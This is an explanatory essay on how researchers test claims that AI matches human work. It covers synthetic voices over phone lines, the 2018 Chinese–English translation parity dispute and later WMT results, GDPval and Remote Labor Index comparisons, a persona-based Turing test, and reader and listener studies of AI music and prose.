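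They would have liked to measure whether callers completed a task and how long it took, but considered this impractical because such tests are long and may need systems that generate speech during the call. Many systems now do this, which removes one of the obstacles.

In a live conversation, a caller who suspects they are talking to a machine may be reacting to the words rather than the voice. That doesn't matter if the developer claims that the whole assistant passes for a person. If the claim is only about the voice, the human and the machine need to say the same words, which is difficult when the caller can say anything.

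### Phone lines and noise

A synthetic voice that seems as intelligible as a human over headphones may be less intelligible over a poor phone connection. In the 2009 Blizzard Challenge, participants built voices from about 15 hours of recordings of one British man. Listeners heard nonsense sentences once each and typed them out. Their error rate for one system did not differ significantly from their error rate for the speaker himself. In a separate test, the organisers passed the speech through a simulated phone line of fairly low quality, and every synthetic voice was less intelligible than the speaker.

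King and Karaiskos warn that the two tests used different listeners and sentences, so no one can calculate how much each system lost. But greater statistical power doesn't explain why the tie disappeared in the phone test, which had only about 86 responses per voice, compared with about 150 in the main test. A likely reason is that natural speech signals each sound in several ways at once, so some cues survive when the phone line removes others.

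Background noise has also tended to harm synthetic speech more than natural speech, but developers can design a voice to be easier to understand in noise. In the 2010 Blizzard Challenge, one adjusted system was more intelligible in noise than the natural recordings used to build it. That comparison favored the synthetic voice, because the speaker had recorded in a quiet room and had no reason to speak up. Other researchers compared a range of adjustments in 2013 and found that synthetic speech in noise was always less intelligible than ordinary natural speech, although the adjustments narrowed the gap significantly.

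These experiments used older technology, and the losses may be quite different in size for current voices. They also measured only whether people understood the words. A poor loudspeaker could hide a metallic edge that headphones would reveal, making it easier for a machine to pass as human, but it could also make the machine's words harder to follow. A test over a phone line should therefore measure both how human the voice sounds and how well people understand it.

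### A sip and a week at home

Food companies have a similar problem. In a central-location test, people come to a hall or a shopping centre and try small samples of several products, one after another. In a home-use test, they take a product home and use it as they normally would, often for a week or more. The central-location test is quicker, easier to control and more like a listening test.

A short test and real use can give opposite results. In *Blink* (2005), the journalist Malcolm Gladwell quotes Carol Dollard, who developed new products for Pepsi, saying she had seen this many times. Her explanation is that a sip can taste good when a whole bottle doesn't, and sweetness is the usual example. This is an insider's account without published figures. A better-known case is New Coke, a sweeter formula that Coca-Cola introduced in 1985 after it won in nearly 200,000 taste tests. The company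 brought back the old drink within three months. But many customers were angry about losing a familiar product, so the case doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the difference between a sip and a whole can.

A lively synthetic voice could be like the sweeter drink, winning a ten-second comparison but becoming tiresome over a week. Iribe and Kumar worry about the opposite fault, that an emotionally flat assistant becomes exhausting once the novelty wears off, but they offer no data for this. Both ideas are plausible, and a test in which each listener hears a voice for a few seconds can't show which is right. That would take something like a home-use test, in which some people use one voice at home and others use the other, and researchers record their later ratings and whether they are still using it.

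With repeated use, people may also get used to a synthetic voice's odd rhythm and understand it better after a few days, even as they become surer that it is a machine. A developer would then have stronger evidence that the voice is useful but weaker evidence that listeners can't tell it from a human.

### Voices with no use case

In their advice to reviewers, Cooper and colleagues describe a very common kind of paper that has a "no use case" use case. The developers build a general-purpose voice and show that isolated sentences sound more natural than those of an earlier system, but never say what the voice is for. Cooper and colleagues advise reviewers to ask these developers why the new system did better, and not to automatically demand a mean opinion score when a paper has a more specific purpose.

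Cooper and colleagues argue that "naturalness" is underspecified, because what sounds natural depends on the situation and the listener. A bright, rising delivery may sound natural in an advertisement but jarring in a call about test results. They also say that language learners should help evaluate voices meant for them. A claim that a voice "matches human speech" is underspecified in the same way, because it leaves out what the human is doing and for whom.

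King (2014) was already complaining in *Measuring a decade of progress in Text-to-Speech* that most systems aimed at a "general purpose" application that does not exist. He thought researchers avoided more realistic tests partly because these cost more and yield fewer answers per hour, and perhaps partly out of laziness. Developers can reasonably reply that a company selling one voice to thousands of customers cannot test every use, and that a shared general test at least lets people compare systems. But such a test supports only a claim about general quality on short sentences, and customers still have to find out whether the voice suits them.

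The text a voice reads also matters. Hjuler, Tran and Sitbon (2026), in *Listenability of Synthetic Speech*, measured how much effort people needed to follow synthetic speech and how well they understood it, using radio transcripts, formal writing, simplified writing and text by language models. Listeners found the written sources easier than the radio transcripts, even though only the transcripts had started as speech. Text from language models was as easy to listen to as text from Wikipedia.

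This preliminary study compared texts, not voices, so it can't show whether a person would have read the transcripts better. That seems likely, though, because a transcript leaves out the pauses and stresses that made the original easy to follow, and a good reader can restore them. A developer who tests only tidy sentences would not find out whether the machine can restore them too.

### When a short test is enough

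Some voices are used in much the same way as they are heard in a listening test. Lifts announce floors and buses announce stops in short, separate phrases that need no reply. If such a voice does as well as a person's on those phrases, played through the loudspeaker and noise of a real bus, everyday use would show little more than the effect of hearing it every day.

A short test can also be harder than real use. King defends nonsense sentences on these grounds, though they are unrealistic. If listeners understand a synthesizer as well as a person when they can't guess words from context, they should do at least as well with ordinary sentences. Laboratory tests may enlarge the difference between two systems, but they should still show which is better. King does not extend the argument to the quiet booth or to listeners giving the task their full attention, because these conditions make the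 test easier than real use.

The same reasoning applies to the other differences between the test and real use. A tie carries over more safely when the test was at least as demanding as real use in every respect that matters. Sesame's test played clips without context, which was less demanding than a conversation, so the tie with the actors carried over poorly.

Failures on short clips often carry over to real use better than successes do. If listeners can tell within ten seconds that a voice is a machine, a ten-minute call will rarely change their minds. But a phone line may hide the flaw they noticed, and listeners in Clark and colleagues' study rated synthetic turns higher when the preceding speech was also synthetic.

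Ten-second clips are close in length to the short messages on the pharmacy's dosage line, but a test that uses them leaves out the phone connection, the caller's hearing and the need to remember a number until the call ends. Before replacing the recorded pharmacist, the pharmacy could play both versions over real phones to older customers and ask them to write down the dose.

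## How did the same dispute go in machine translation?

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators. By August, two other groups had run new tests on the same translations, and each found that people preferred the professionals' work under some conditions. The dispute is easy to follow because Microsoft published its system's output, the human translations and the individual ratings.

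### Microsoft's claim

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) counted a machine as reaching parity if its scores did not differ significantly from those of human translations. Xu Tan, who worked on the paper, later adapted this definition for NaturalSpeech.

The texts came from the 2017 test at WMT, a yearly conference whose organisers have people rate competing translation systems. Microsoft hired bilingual crowd workers, who saw one Chinese sentence with one English translation and rated how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning on a slider from 0 to 100. The sentences came in random order, so raters never read an article from start to finish. Each round had 15 raters and nine translations of every sentence. Three were human, three came from versions of Microsoft's new system, and three came from existing systems.

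The researchers had one sample of sentences rated three times, then collected ratings for three new samples. The table shows average scores for the version that later researchers retested and for two of the human translations.

| Translation | Sample 1 (three rounds) | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, from scratch | 68.5 | 68.6 | 67.4 | 66.6 |
| Microsoft's system | 69.0 | 67.9 | 65.3 | 65.2 |
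| Human, correcting Google Translate | 67.3 | 64.8 | 67.1 | 63.4 |

No sample showed a significant difference between Microsoft's system and the human translation made from scratch. In the first sample, the system also beat WMT's own human translation by seven points. Hassan and colleagues attributed this gap to errors in WMT's translation, and reported that people hired to translate often use online translation tools or barely know one of the languages. A developer could therefore have claimed parity or a clear win, depending on which human translation it compared its system with.

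Hassan and colleagues claimed parity only for this test set and these human translations, not for other languages or subjects. They also noted that a system at parity can still make errors. They checked 500 of the system's sentences and found wrong words in about 8%, bad grammar in 6% and missing words in 5%. They gave no matching count for the human translations, so these figures don't show whether the system or the human translators made more mistakes.

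### How much could the ratings settle?

The human translation scored higher in three of the four samples. Its average lead was about 0.9 points, or 0.05 standard deviations after adjusting for harsh and generous raters. With about 600 ratings of each translation per sample, the standard error of the difference is about 0.06 standard deviations, so a test on one sample would detect a lead of this size only about one time in seven. Even with all four samples combined, the lead falls just short of being statistically significant.

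But the ratings rule out a large gap. If the ratings are independent, the 90% confidence interval for the human translation's lead over Microsoft's system runs from about 0 to 0.10 standard deviations. Its lead over Google's public system was 0.69. Microsoft could probably have passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.15.

More ratings of the same kind might have revealed a small human lead, but they could not show whether crowd workers reading single sentences noticed the faults that mattered. The damaged translations that Microsoft inserted to catch inattentive raters could not show this either, because the damage was meant to be noticeable.

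### Whole articles instead of single sentences

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) hired professional translators with at least three years' experience. The translators saw the human and Microsoft versions of a text together and chose the better one or called it a tie. Four also saw the Chinese original and judged which version expressed its meaning more adequately. Another four saw only the translations and judged which was better English. The texts were 50 whole articles and a set of single sentences in random order. The table counts the choices, with ties calculated from the study's percentages.

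| Question | Text shown | Chose human | Chose machine | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Single sentences | 86 | 103 | 19 |
| Meaning | Whole articles | 104 | 74 | 22 |
| Better English | Single sentences | 106 | 66 | 36 |
| Better English | Whole articles | 99 | 44 | 57 |

When the professionals judged the meaning of single sentences, they chose the machine translation slightly more often, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24). With whole articles, they preferred the human translation. One article was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it had no way to keep the name the same, and it called the app "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different sentences. A rater who sees only one of those sentences can't tell that the name has changed.

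The result for the meaning of whole articles is less certain than its p-value of below 0.05 suggests, because four translators judged the same 50 articles and their verdicts may not be independent. If two translators' verdicts on the same article have a correlation of about 0.2, which is close to the level of agreement in the study, the p-value rises to about 0.07. The preference for the human's English remains statistically significant after the same correction.

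The researchers were surprised that the professionals preferred the human's English even in single sentences, because fluency was supposed to be the strength of this kind of system. They suggest that the translators who judged meaning, most of them native Chinese speakers, may have been more lenient toward English that followed the Chinese closely.

### Texts that were already translations

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, noticed that about half of the "Chinese" test sentences were originally written in English. WMT's organisers had them translated into Chinese so that they could use the same texts in both directions. For those sentences, Microsoft's system was translating English news back into English, which is probably easier because translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. Toral and colleagues found that, in samples of equal length,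 the ratio of different words to total words was 13% higher in the articles originally written in Chinese.

They then had five bilingual people rank the human, Microsoft and Google translations of 503 sentences from 49 articles. The evaluators read each article in order, with the previous and next sentences visible. Two were professional translators, and three were language-technology researchers with no translation qualifications. The study used TrueSkill, which estimates the strength of competitors from their wins and losses, to convert the rankings to scores.

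| Texts and evaluators | Human score | Microsoft score | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in English, all evaluators | 0.77 | 1.06 | −0.29 |
| Written in Chinese, all evaluators | 1.94 | 1.20 | 0.74 |
| Written in Chinese, professionals only | 2.25 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| Written in Chinese, non-professionals only | 1.32 | 0.94 | 0.38 |

The human lead was significant for texts written in Chinese, both for all evaluators and for the professionals alone. The other two differences were not significant. The professionals agreed with each other more than the non-professionals did (0.25 against 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement), though neither figure is high.

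Toral and colleagues also reanalysed Microsoft's ratings. For sentences originally written in Chinese, the crowd workers had scored the human translation about five points higher out of 100 than the machine's, a significant difference when these sentences were analysed alone. For sentences originally written in English, the machine scored slightly higher, but not significantly. Microsoft's system scored more than six points higher on the sentences from English than on those from Chinese, while the human translations scored about the same on both.

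### Which change did most to alter the verdict?

The original language of the texts seems to best explain the different results. Removing the sentences originally written in English turned Microsoft's tie into a human lead, with the raters, scale and single-sentence format unchanged. In the new rankings, the original language shifted the human lead by about 1.0 on the TrueSkill scale, while the difference between professionals and non-professionals was about 0.7.

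But the professionals in the study by Läubli and colleagues saw only texts written in Chinese, and they still did not prefer the human translation when they judged the meaning of single sentences. That test had only 189 choices other than ties, so it could have missed a small human lead, but probably not a large one. Showing whole articles raised the human translation's share of such choices from 46% to 58%.

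Evidence about the raters' skill is weaker. Toral and colleagues used only two professional raters and three non-professionals, and all of them saw the neighbouring sentences, so the study can't isolate the effect of context. Neither group tested every combination of original language, context and skill, so nobody can add up the effects.

Poor human translations may also have made the machine look better by comparison. Toral and colleagues found important problems in the human translations, including the one Microsoft had commissioned.

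Läubli and colleagues noted that Microsoft's test had followed the best practice of the time, but thought that this practice was failing as machines improved. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) followed up the re-tests with advice for later evaluators. The same year, *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) re-examined new claims from WMT's 2019 competition.

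### Professionals who mark the errors

A rater who gives one overall score can easily miss a wrong name. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator marks each error, labels its type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and grades it minor or major. A formula then adds up the penalties. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professionals using MQM ranked human and machine translations differently from crowd workers and more clearly preferred the human ones.

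WMT has since adopted a quicker version called Error Span Annotation (ESA). Raters highlight errors and grade their severity, then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves. Marking the errors first makes raters less likely to overlook them when scoring.

Raters still disagree when they mark errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found low agreement among human raters, and the level of agreement varied substantially with the marking method, the languages and the kind of text. For some tasks, the language models' annotations matched people's about as closely as different people's annotations matched each other.

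### Where machines now lead

By 2024, general-purpose language models had overtaken most specialised translation systems. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet won in nine language pairs. The 2025 competition compared machine translations with new human ones in 15 pairs, and a machine beat the human in nine.

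*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a much harder test than Microsoft's. Systems translated every text from the language it was originally written in. Raters saw passages within their documents, and for speech they could watch the video. The organisers used software to pick out news, speech and social media texts that looked hard to translate, then had people rate the half of the material on which systems' translations differed most.

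The table covers the 13 pairs with both a human translation and ESA scores. Scores are comparable only within a row. In every row, the difference between the human and the best machine is statistically significant.

| Translation | Human | Best machine | Human lead | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 9.9 | 5 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 4.3 | 8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 3.4 | 40 |
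| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | −0.2 | 4 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | −2.3 | 4 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | −2.8 | 7 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | −3.0 | 2 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | −4.2 | 1 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | −5.5 | 4 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | −6.3 | 39 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | −7.9 | 1 |
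| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | −12.9 | 6 |

In the two other pairs, professionals used the full MQM method. The human translation came first from Japanese to Chinese and tied with two machines from English to Korean. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest system overall, best or joint best among the machines in 14 of the 16 pairs that people rated. (The sixteenth, English to Italian, had no human translation.)

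Machines no longer have the handicap that led raters to prefer human translations to Microsoft's when they judged whole articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated 95% of the documents in one go, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 97%. The organisers had also removed the advantage that machines got from source texts that were already translations. The machines' lead in most of these languages is therefore much better evidence than Microsoft's tie in 2018.

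The evidence is better for some languages than others. A single rater judged English to Czech, and another judged Czech to German, so a different rater might have produced a different ranking. English to Chinese had 39 raters, but their scores for the same passages had an average correlation of only 0.23. For Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, the machine's win means little because raters found both versions almost worthless and several systems often wrote Swahili instead.

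The quality of the human translations also varied. Different agencies produced them for different languages, and Kocmi and colleagues caution that they did not necessarily go through the editing that a published book or sworn legal translation would. The Russian human translation, which trailed the best machine by 13 points, also received the lowest score from two AI judges. The results support the claim that machines now match or beat ordinary agency work in many languages. They are weaker evidence of how machines compare with the best translators when those translators have time and an editor.

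### What kind of text, and what counts as good?

In most languages, the top scores were lowest for speech, probably because systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. For the Czech recordings, the human translators first corrected the transcript against the video, so they had a better source than machines that used only the transcript.

Literary texts got the highest scores, but this is weak evidence that machines have mastered fiction. The English sample was two chapters of one amateur story, which the organisers had not selected for difficulty. Scoring translations by marking their errors also gives no credit for style, so an error-free translation could lose the author's voice with little effect on its score.

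One researcher with translation experience tried to correct for this in Serbian. The researcher rated 40 documents again, marking both errors and exceptionally good passages, which used natural idiom that departed from the English but kept its meaning. These good passages made up about 4.2% of the human translation and 3.5% of Gemini's. GemTrans, a smaller system, reached 5.7% but made many grammatical errors. Gemini stayed ahead of the human even with credit for good passages. Of the 15 translated passages with no errors, seven were Gemini's and three were the human's.

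The researcher also found that the official raters had left some non-existent words unmarked and marked some correct passages as errors. The new ratings suggested that the official test may have underrated the human translator, whose work was about level with that of GPT-4.1 and a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT. The new ratings did not reverse Gemini's lead.

### When the human translation starts with a machine

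For its 2026 competition, WMT moved to contrastive ratings, in which a person sees several translations of the same text together. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes the approach. It should have the same advantage over separate ratings as paired comparisons of voices do.

The human translations changed as well. WMT (2026) told participants in its automatic scoring task that any reference translations would be machine output that people had corrected, or that software had selected and checked. A system that matches such a reference has matched a person working with a machine, not a translator working from scratch.

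*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gives an early sign of how large the difference may be. Its AI judge ranked the 2026 entries without seeing a reference translation. Human-corrected machine translations came first or second in all six language pairs where they appeared, with an average rank of 1.3. Human translations from scratch had an average rank of 13.3 across seven pairs. The developers caution that the judge may favour polished work, or translations that stay close to the structure of the original, as corrected machine output does. Only human ratings can separate these explanations. In Microsoft's 2018 test, corrected machine translations scored below translations from scratch in all four samples, but the machine output was much worse then.

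## How well do these lessons fit AI writing, music and professional work?

Raters can check a translation's meaning against its source text, but a consultant's report, a song or a short story has no source, and many different versions could be good. Developers and researchers still ask raters to compare AI with people in these fields, and the comparisons have many of the same problems as listening tests.

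### Counting ties in professional work

OpenAI built GDPval to compare AI models with professionals on office work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experienced professionals in 44 occupations turn their own work into tasks. One task, an example in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, is to draw a touring band's stage plan, showing every microphone and loudspeaker. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by a person and by AI models, taking more than an hour on average to grade each comparison.

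Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models in the 2025 study, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the professionals. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 (*Introducing GPT‑5.2*) and 84.9% for GPT-5.5 (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026).

These figures add wins and ties together. Suppose experts prefer the machine's work 35% of the time and the human's 50%, and call the other 15% ties. The machine's win-or-tie rate is 50%, which could be mistaken for parity even though the human's rate is 65% and the human won 59% of the comparisons that had a winner. With the same share of ties, two equally good competitors would each win 42.5% of the time and have a win-or-tie rate of 57.5%. The rate that indicates parity is therefore 50% plus half the share of ties, so readers can't work it out without knowing that share. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the scores, notes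 that the public GDPval leaderboard lists the win rate separately.

Ties matter less when the win-or-tie rate is high. GPT-5.5 lost only 15.1% of its comparisons, so the professionals could have beaten it more often than it beat them only if about 70% were ties. That is very unlikely when experts spend an hour looking for differences. For GPT-5.2, the share would have to be about 42%. OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.2 "outperforms industry professionals" is therefore probably true of these tasks. But it is a superiority claim in the advertising terms described earlier, and a win-or-tie rate is the natural evidence for an unsurpassed claim.

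The verdicts also varied from expert to expert, with two experts agreeing on 71% of comparisons. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to judge comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of the new ratings put GPT-5 ahead. Like careless listening, this disagreement pulls win rates towards the middle, which makes a weak model look better and a strong model's lead look smaller.

The comparisons were not fully blind either. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert who recognised these habits could have marked the work up or down based on their opinion of AI.

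Experts may also have rewarded appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives its win rate as 48% on slide presentations, 46% on PDFs and 14% on plain text, which has no layout. The plain-text tasks came from different occupations, though, so they may have been harder for the model.

GDPval also gives models unusually complete instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Its score on the full prompts, like a synthetic voice's score on tidy sentences, reflects favorable conditions, and managers who write shorter requests should expect worse results.

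More recent comparisons provide less evidence about parity. OpenAI left GDPval out of the score tables in its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, still ranks new models on the GDPval tasks, and in November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points. Artificial Analysis sets the scale by giving another AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 1,600 points. On the usual conversion, Claude Opus 5.5 would beat that model about 82% of the time, but the ranking contains no human work, so it can't show how either model compares with a professional.

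### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on 240 complete projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include 3D models, animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

Evaluators see the AI's work beside the professional's and know which is which. They give the AI's work 1 if a reasonable client would not accept it in place of the professional's, 2 if it is as good, and 3 if it is better. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive a 2 or 3, so it is a win-or-tie rate. The table compares automation rates from the project's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, with OpenAI's GDPval figures for the same models.

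| Model | GDPval, wins or ties | Remote Labor Index, automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

GPT-5.5 matched or beat a professional on 85% of GDPval tasks but only 6% of the freelance projects. Project length doesn't seem to explain the difference. GDPval win rates fell as tasks got longer, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success on the freelance projects did not fall as the time the professional had needed increased.

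The labelled human version may have made evaluators stricter, as a labelled reference can in a MUSHRA test. This probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because many of the faults were crude. Among the failed projects that Scale Labs analysed, 46% contained amateurish work, 36% were incomplete and 18% had technical problems such as corrupt files. Differences in the kind of work probably explain more of the gap. GDPval tasks mostly require documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many of the freelance projects need design, video or 3D software.

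The highest automation rate so far is 15.8% (38 of 240 projects), for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent in the 2025 paper. The leaderboard gives no confidence interval, but the sampling error alone is about 4.6 points either way. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so 15.8% may understate what its models can do.

Scale Labs also reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence of how well they recognised successful work, because nearly all of the work failed. If two evaluators each passed 2.5% of projects at random, they would agree about 95% of the time. A better check would be how often evaluators agree about the projects that at least one of them passed.

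Both tests leave out parts of real jobs, such as clients who change their minds. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both to go along with real usefulness, but they argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to show that AI could do a whole profession's work.

### When the machine seems more human than the person

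In a Turing test, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games of up to five minutes with 126 students and 158 people from Prolific. In some games, they instructed the AI model to act as a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who writes short messages and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

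| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without | 17% | 25% | 21% |

This percentage has a fixed benchmark, unlike a human fooling rate, because the interrogator must choose one of the two and guessing gives 50%. When GPT-4.5 played the character, interrogators chose the real person 27% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about −0.9.

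GPT-4.5's result is stronger evidence that it can pass for a person than a tie would be. But d′ is clearly negative, which contradicts the claim that people could not tell GPT-4.5 and humans apart. If the interrogators had all chosen the one who seemed less human to them, they would have been right 73% of the time.

The character seems to have fitted the interrogators' idea of a stranger online better than real strangers did. Interrogators most often gave writing style as the reason for their judgments, and one of the better clues to a real person was not knowing something that an AI would know. The researchers covered both by telling the model to drop apostrophes and not to pretend to know much about the world.

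Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as the planted fault because they had to show that a 50% result would mean more than random guessing. Interrogators usually detected it. But as with an obvious anchor in a codec test, detecting ELIZA doesn't prove that they could detect something subtler.

The researchers counted a model as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, which is easier to achieve with a small sample. GPT-4.5 without the character passed on Prolific, where it won 32 of 76 games, because the shortfall was not significant. It clearly failed with the students. The 90% confidence interval for the Prolific result runs from about 33% to 51%, so the model would have failed an equivalence test with a margin of ten points either side of 50%. Llama's overall 56%, which also looks close to a tie, averages a panel that slightly favoured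 the humans and one that clearly favoured the machine.

Much more capable models have appeared since GPT-4.5, but that may matter less in this game than the instructions, which raised GPT-4.5's rate from 36% to 73%. A claim that a model passes a Turing test should therefore specify both the model and the instructions it was given. The instructions may also explain why interrogators who often used chatbots did no better than the others, although experienced users in the study by Russell and colleagues were very good at spotting AI articles, because the character's short, slangy messages would have hidden the habits that such users recognise.

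### Which songs to pair

In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), listeners compared pairs of songs, one made by people and one by AI. They did no better than guessing when the researchers paired the songs at random, but they could tell which was which when the two songs were very similar.

Two random songs may differ in genre, tempo, singer and recording quality, none of which reliably shows which song a machine made. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) cites a finding that listeners are more likely to attribute electronic music to AI, so they will often guess wrong when only the human song is electronic. When the two songs are similar, more of the remaining differences come from the use of AI, such as synthetic-sounding vocals. Girard and colleagues' customer-service study gave listeners the same advantage by having the actor and the synthetic voice speak the same line.

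A developer could pair AI songs with human ones at random and truthfully report that listeners were guessing. Random pairs are a reasonable test of whether someone playing a mixed playlist would notice the AI songs, but a poor test of whether AI songs are indistinguishable from human ones, because musical differences between the paired songs make signs of AI harder to hear.

Listeners' beliefs also affect what they hear. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* describes an experiment in which people who received false information about a piece's origin reported musical differences that did not exist. A tester who accidentally reveals the origin, through a file name or a comment, may therefore measure listeners' opinions of AI instead of the music.

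The *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) reports that researchers have no standard method for comparing music. Many use a Turing-style test and treat listeners' failure to identify the machine's music as evidence that it is at least as good as human music. The survey objects that music can be hard to distinguish from human work without being good, and that such tests reward imitation over creativity. A generator could pass easily by producing competent, ordinary pop songs, and listeners might mistake a person's very strange piece for a machine's.

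### Trained readers and general readers

The results of comparing AI and human prose depend on who reads it. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with creative-writing degrees and 516 college-educated general readers made 10,920 judgements on pairs of excerpts. When the AI models worked only from a prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. General readers chose the AI's writing as the better-quality excerpt in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model.

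The trained readers also agreed with one another more about quality, scoring 0.41 against the general readers' 0.08 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers expected tastes to differ more among general readers. Some general readers may also not have read closely, and the agreement score can't separate the two explanations.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) also tested models fine-tuned (trained further) on a particular author's books. The table shows how often a majority of each panel voted for the human excerpt. Most of the figures are derived from the gaps and changes the study reports.

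| What readers judged | Trained readers, prompted AI | Trained readers, fine-tuned AI | General readers, prompted AI | General readers, fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing quality | 82.7% | 37.8% | 44.0% | 31.1% |
| Likeness to the author's style | 72.0% | 18.9% | 52.7% | 20.0% |

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, trained readers chose the fine-tuned AI 62% of the time for quality and 81% of the time for style, so they evidently saw a difference and preferred the AI's version. The paper nonetheless concludes that fine-tuning seems to make AI writing indistinguishable even to trained writers. Fine-tuning removed most of the disagreement between the two panels, but it did not produce a tie between AI and human writing. A preference test does not measure whether readers could have identified the AI's writing.

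Each fine-tuning figure is based on 90 votes, with a margin of error of roughly ten points for quality. The AI beat excerpts by writers with creative-writing training who were imitating an author's style, so the result doesn't show that it writes better than the author.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists several earlier studies that differed in both their readers and their writers. In two of them, ordinary readers favored AI writing, in one case over work by famous authors such as Shakespeare. In two others, literary experts preferred the work of professional writers. All of these studies used models from 2025 or before, and the results for fine-tuned models suggest that expert panels no longer always prefer human writing.

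### Where the analogy fails

A codec test compares audio with an original, but a professional's report is one of many good answers, and experts may disagree about which is best. Inaudible faults also don't matter in a listening test because they do listeners no harm, but a wrong figure in a tax return or an engineering drawing can do great harm precisely because nobody noticed it.

Experts who grade GDPval tasks took about 109 minutes to assess a piece of work that takes a professional about 404 minutes to do, so they can't have redone it. They will have found errors that stood out and probably missed some others. Patwardhan and colleagues had further experts rate how serious GPT-5's losses were, and about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so that is nearly 2% of all its work. But nobody applied the same scale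 to its wins or to the professionals' work, where other errors may have gone unnoticed.

One Remote Labor Index project required realistic images of a redesigned bathroom, produced from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed. A quick look would miss this error, and an evaluator had to open the model to find it.

The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale Labs, tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge tuned to match their pass rate on earlier models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.3%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, as predictors of speech quality sometimes do, but greatly overstated how close the newest ones came to professionals. Adding raters doesn't correct such errors if all of them judge only surface qualities.

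Listening tests also use average scores, which suit telephone lines because callers want every call to be good. A publisher who receives 100 manuscripts and prints one cares only about the best. Suppose human manuscripts have an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the machine's are slightly better on average, at 0.3, but vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If one human and one machine manuscript are picked at random, the machine's is better 61% of the time. But the best of 100 human manuscripts will score about 2.5 on average, and the best of 100 from the machine about 1.55.

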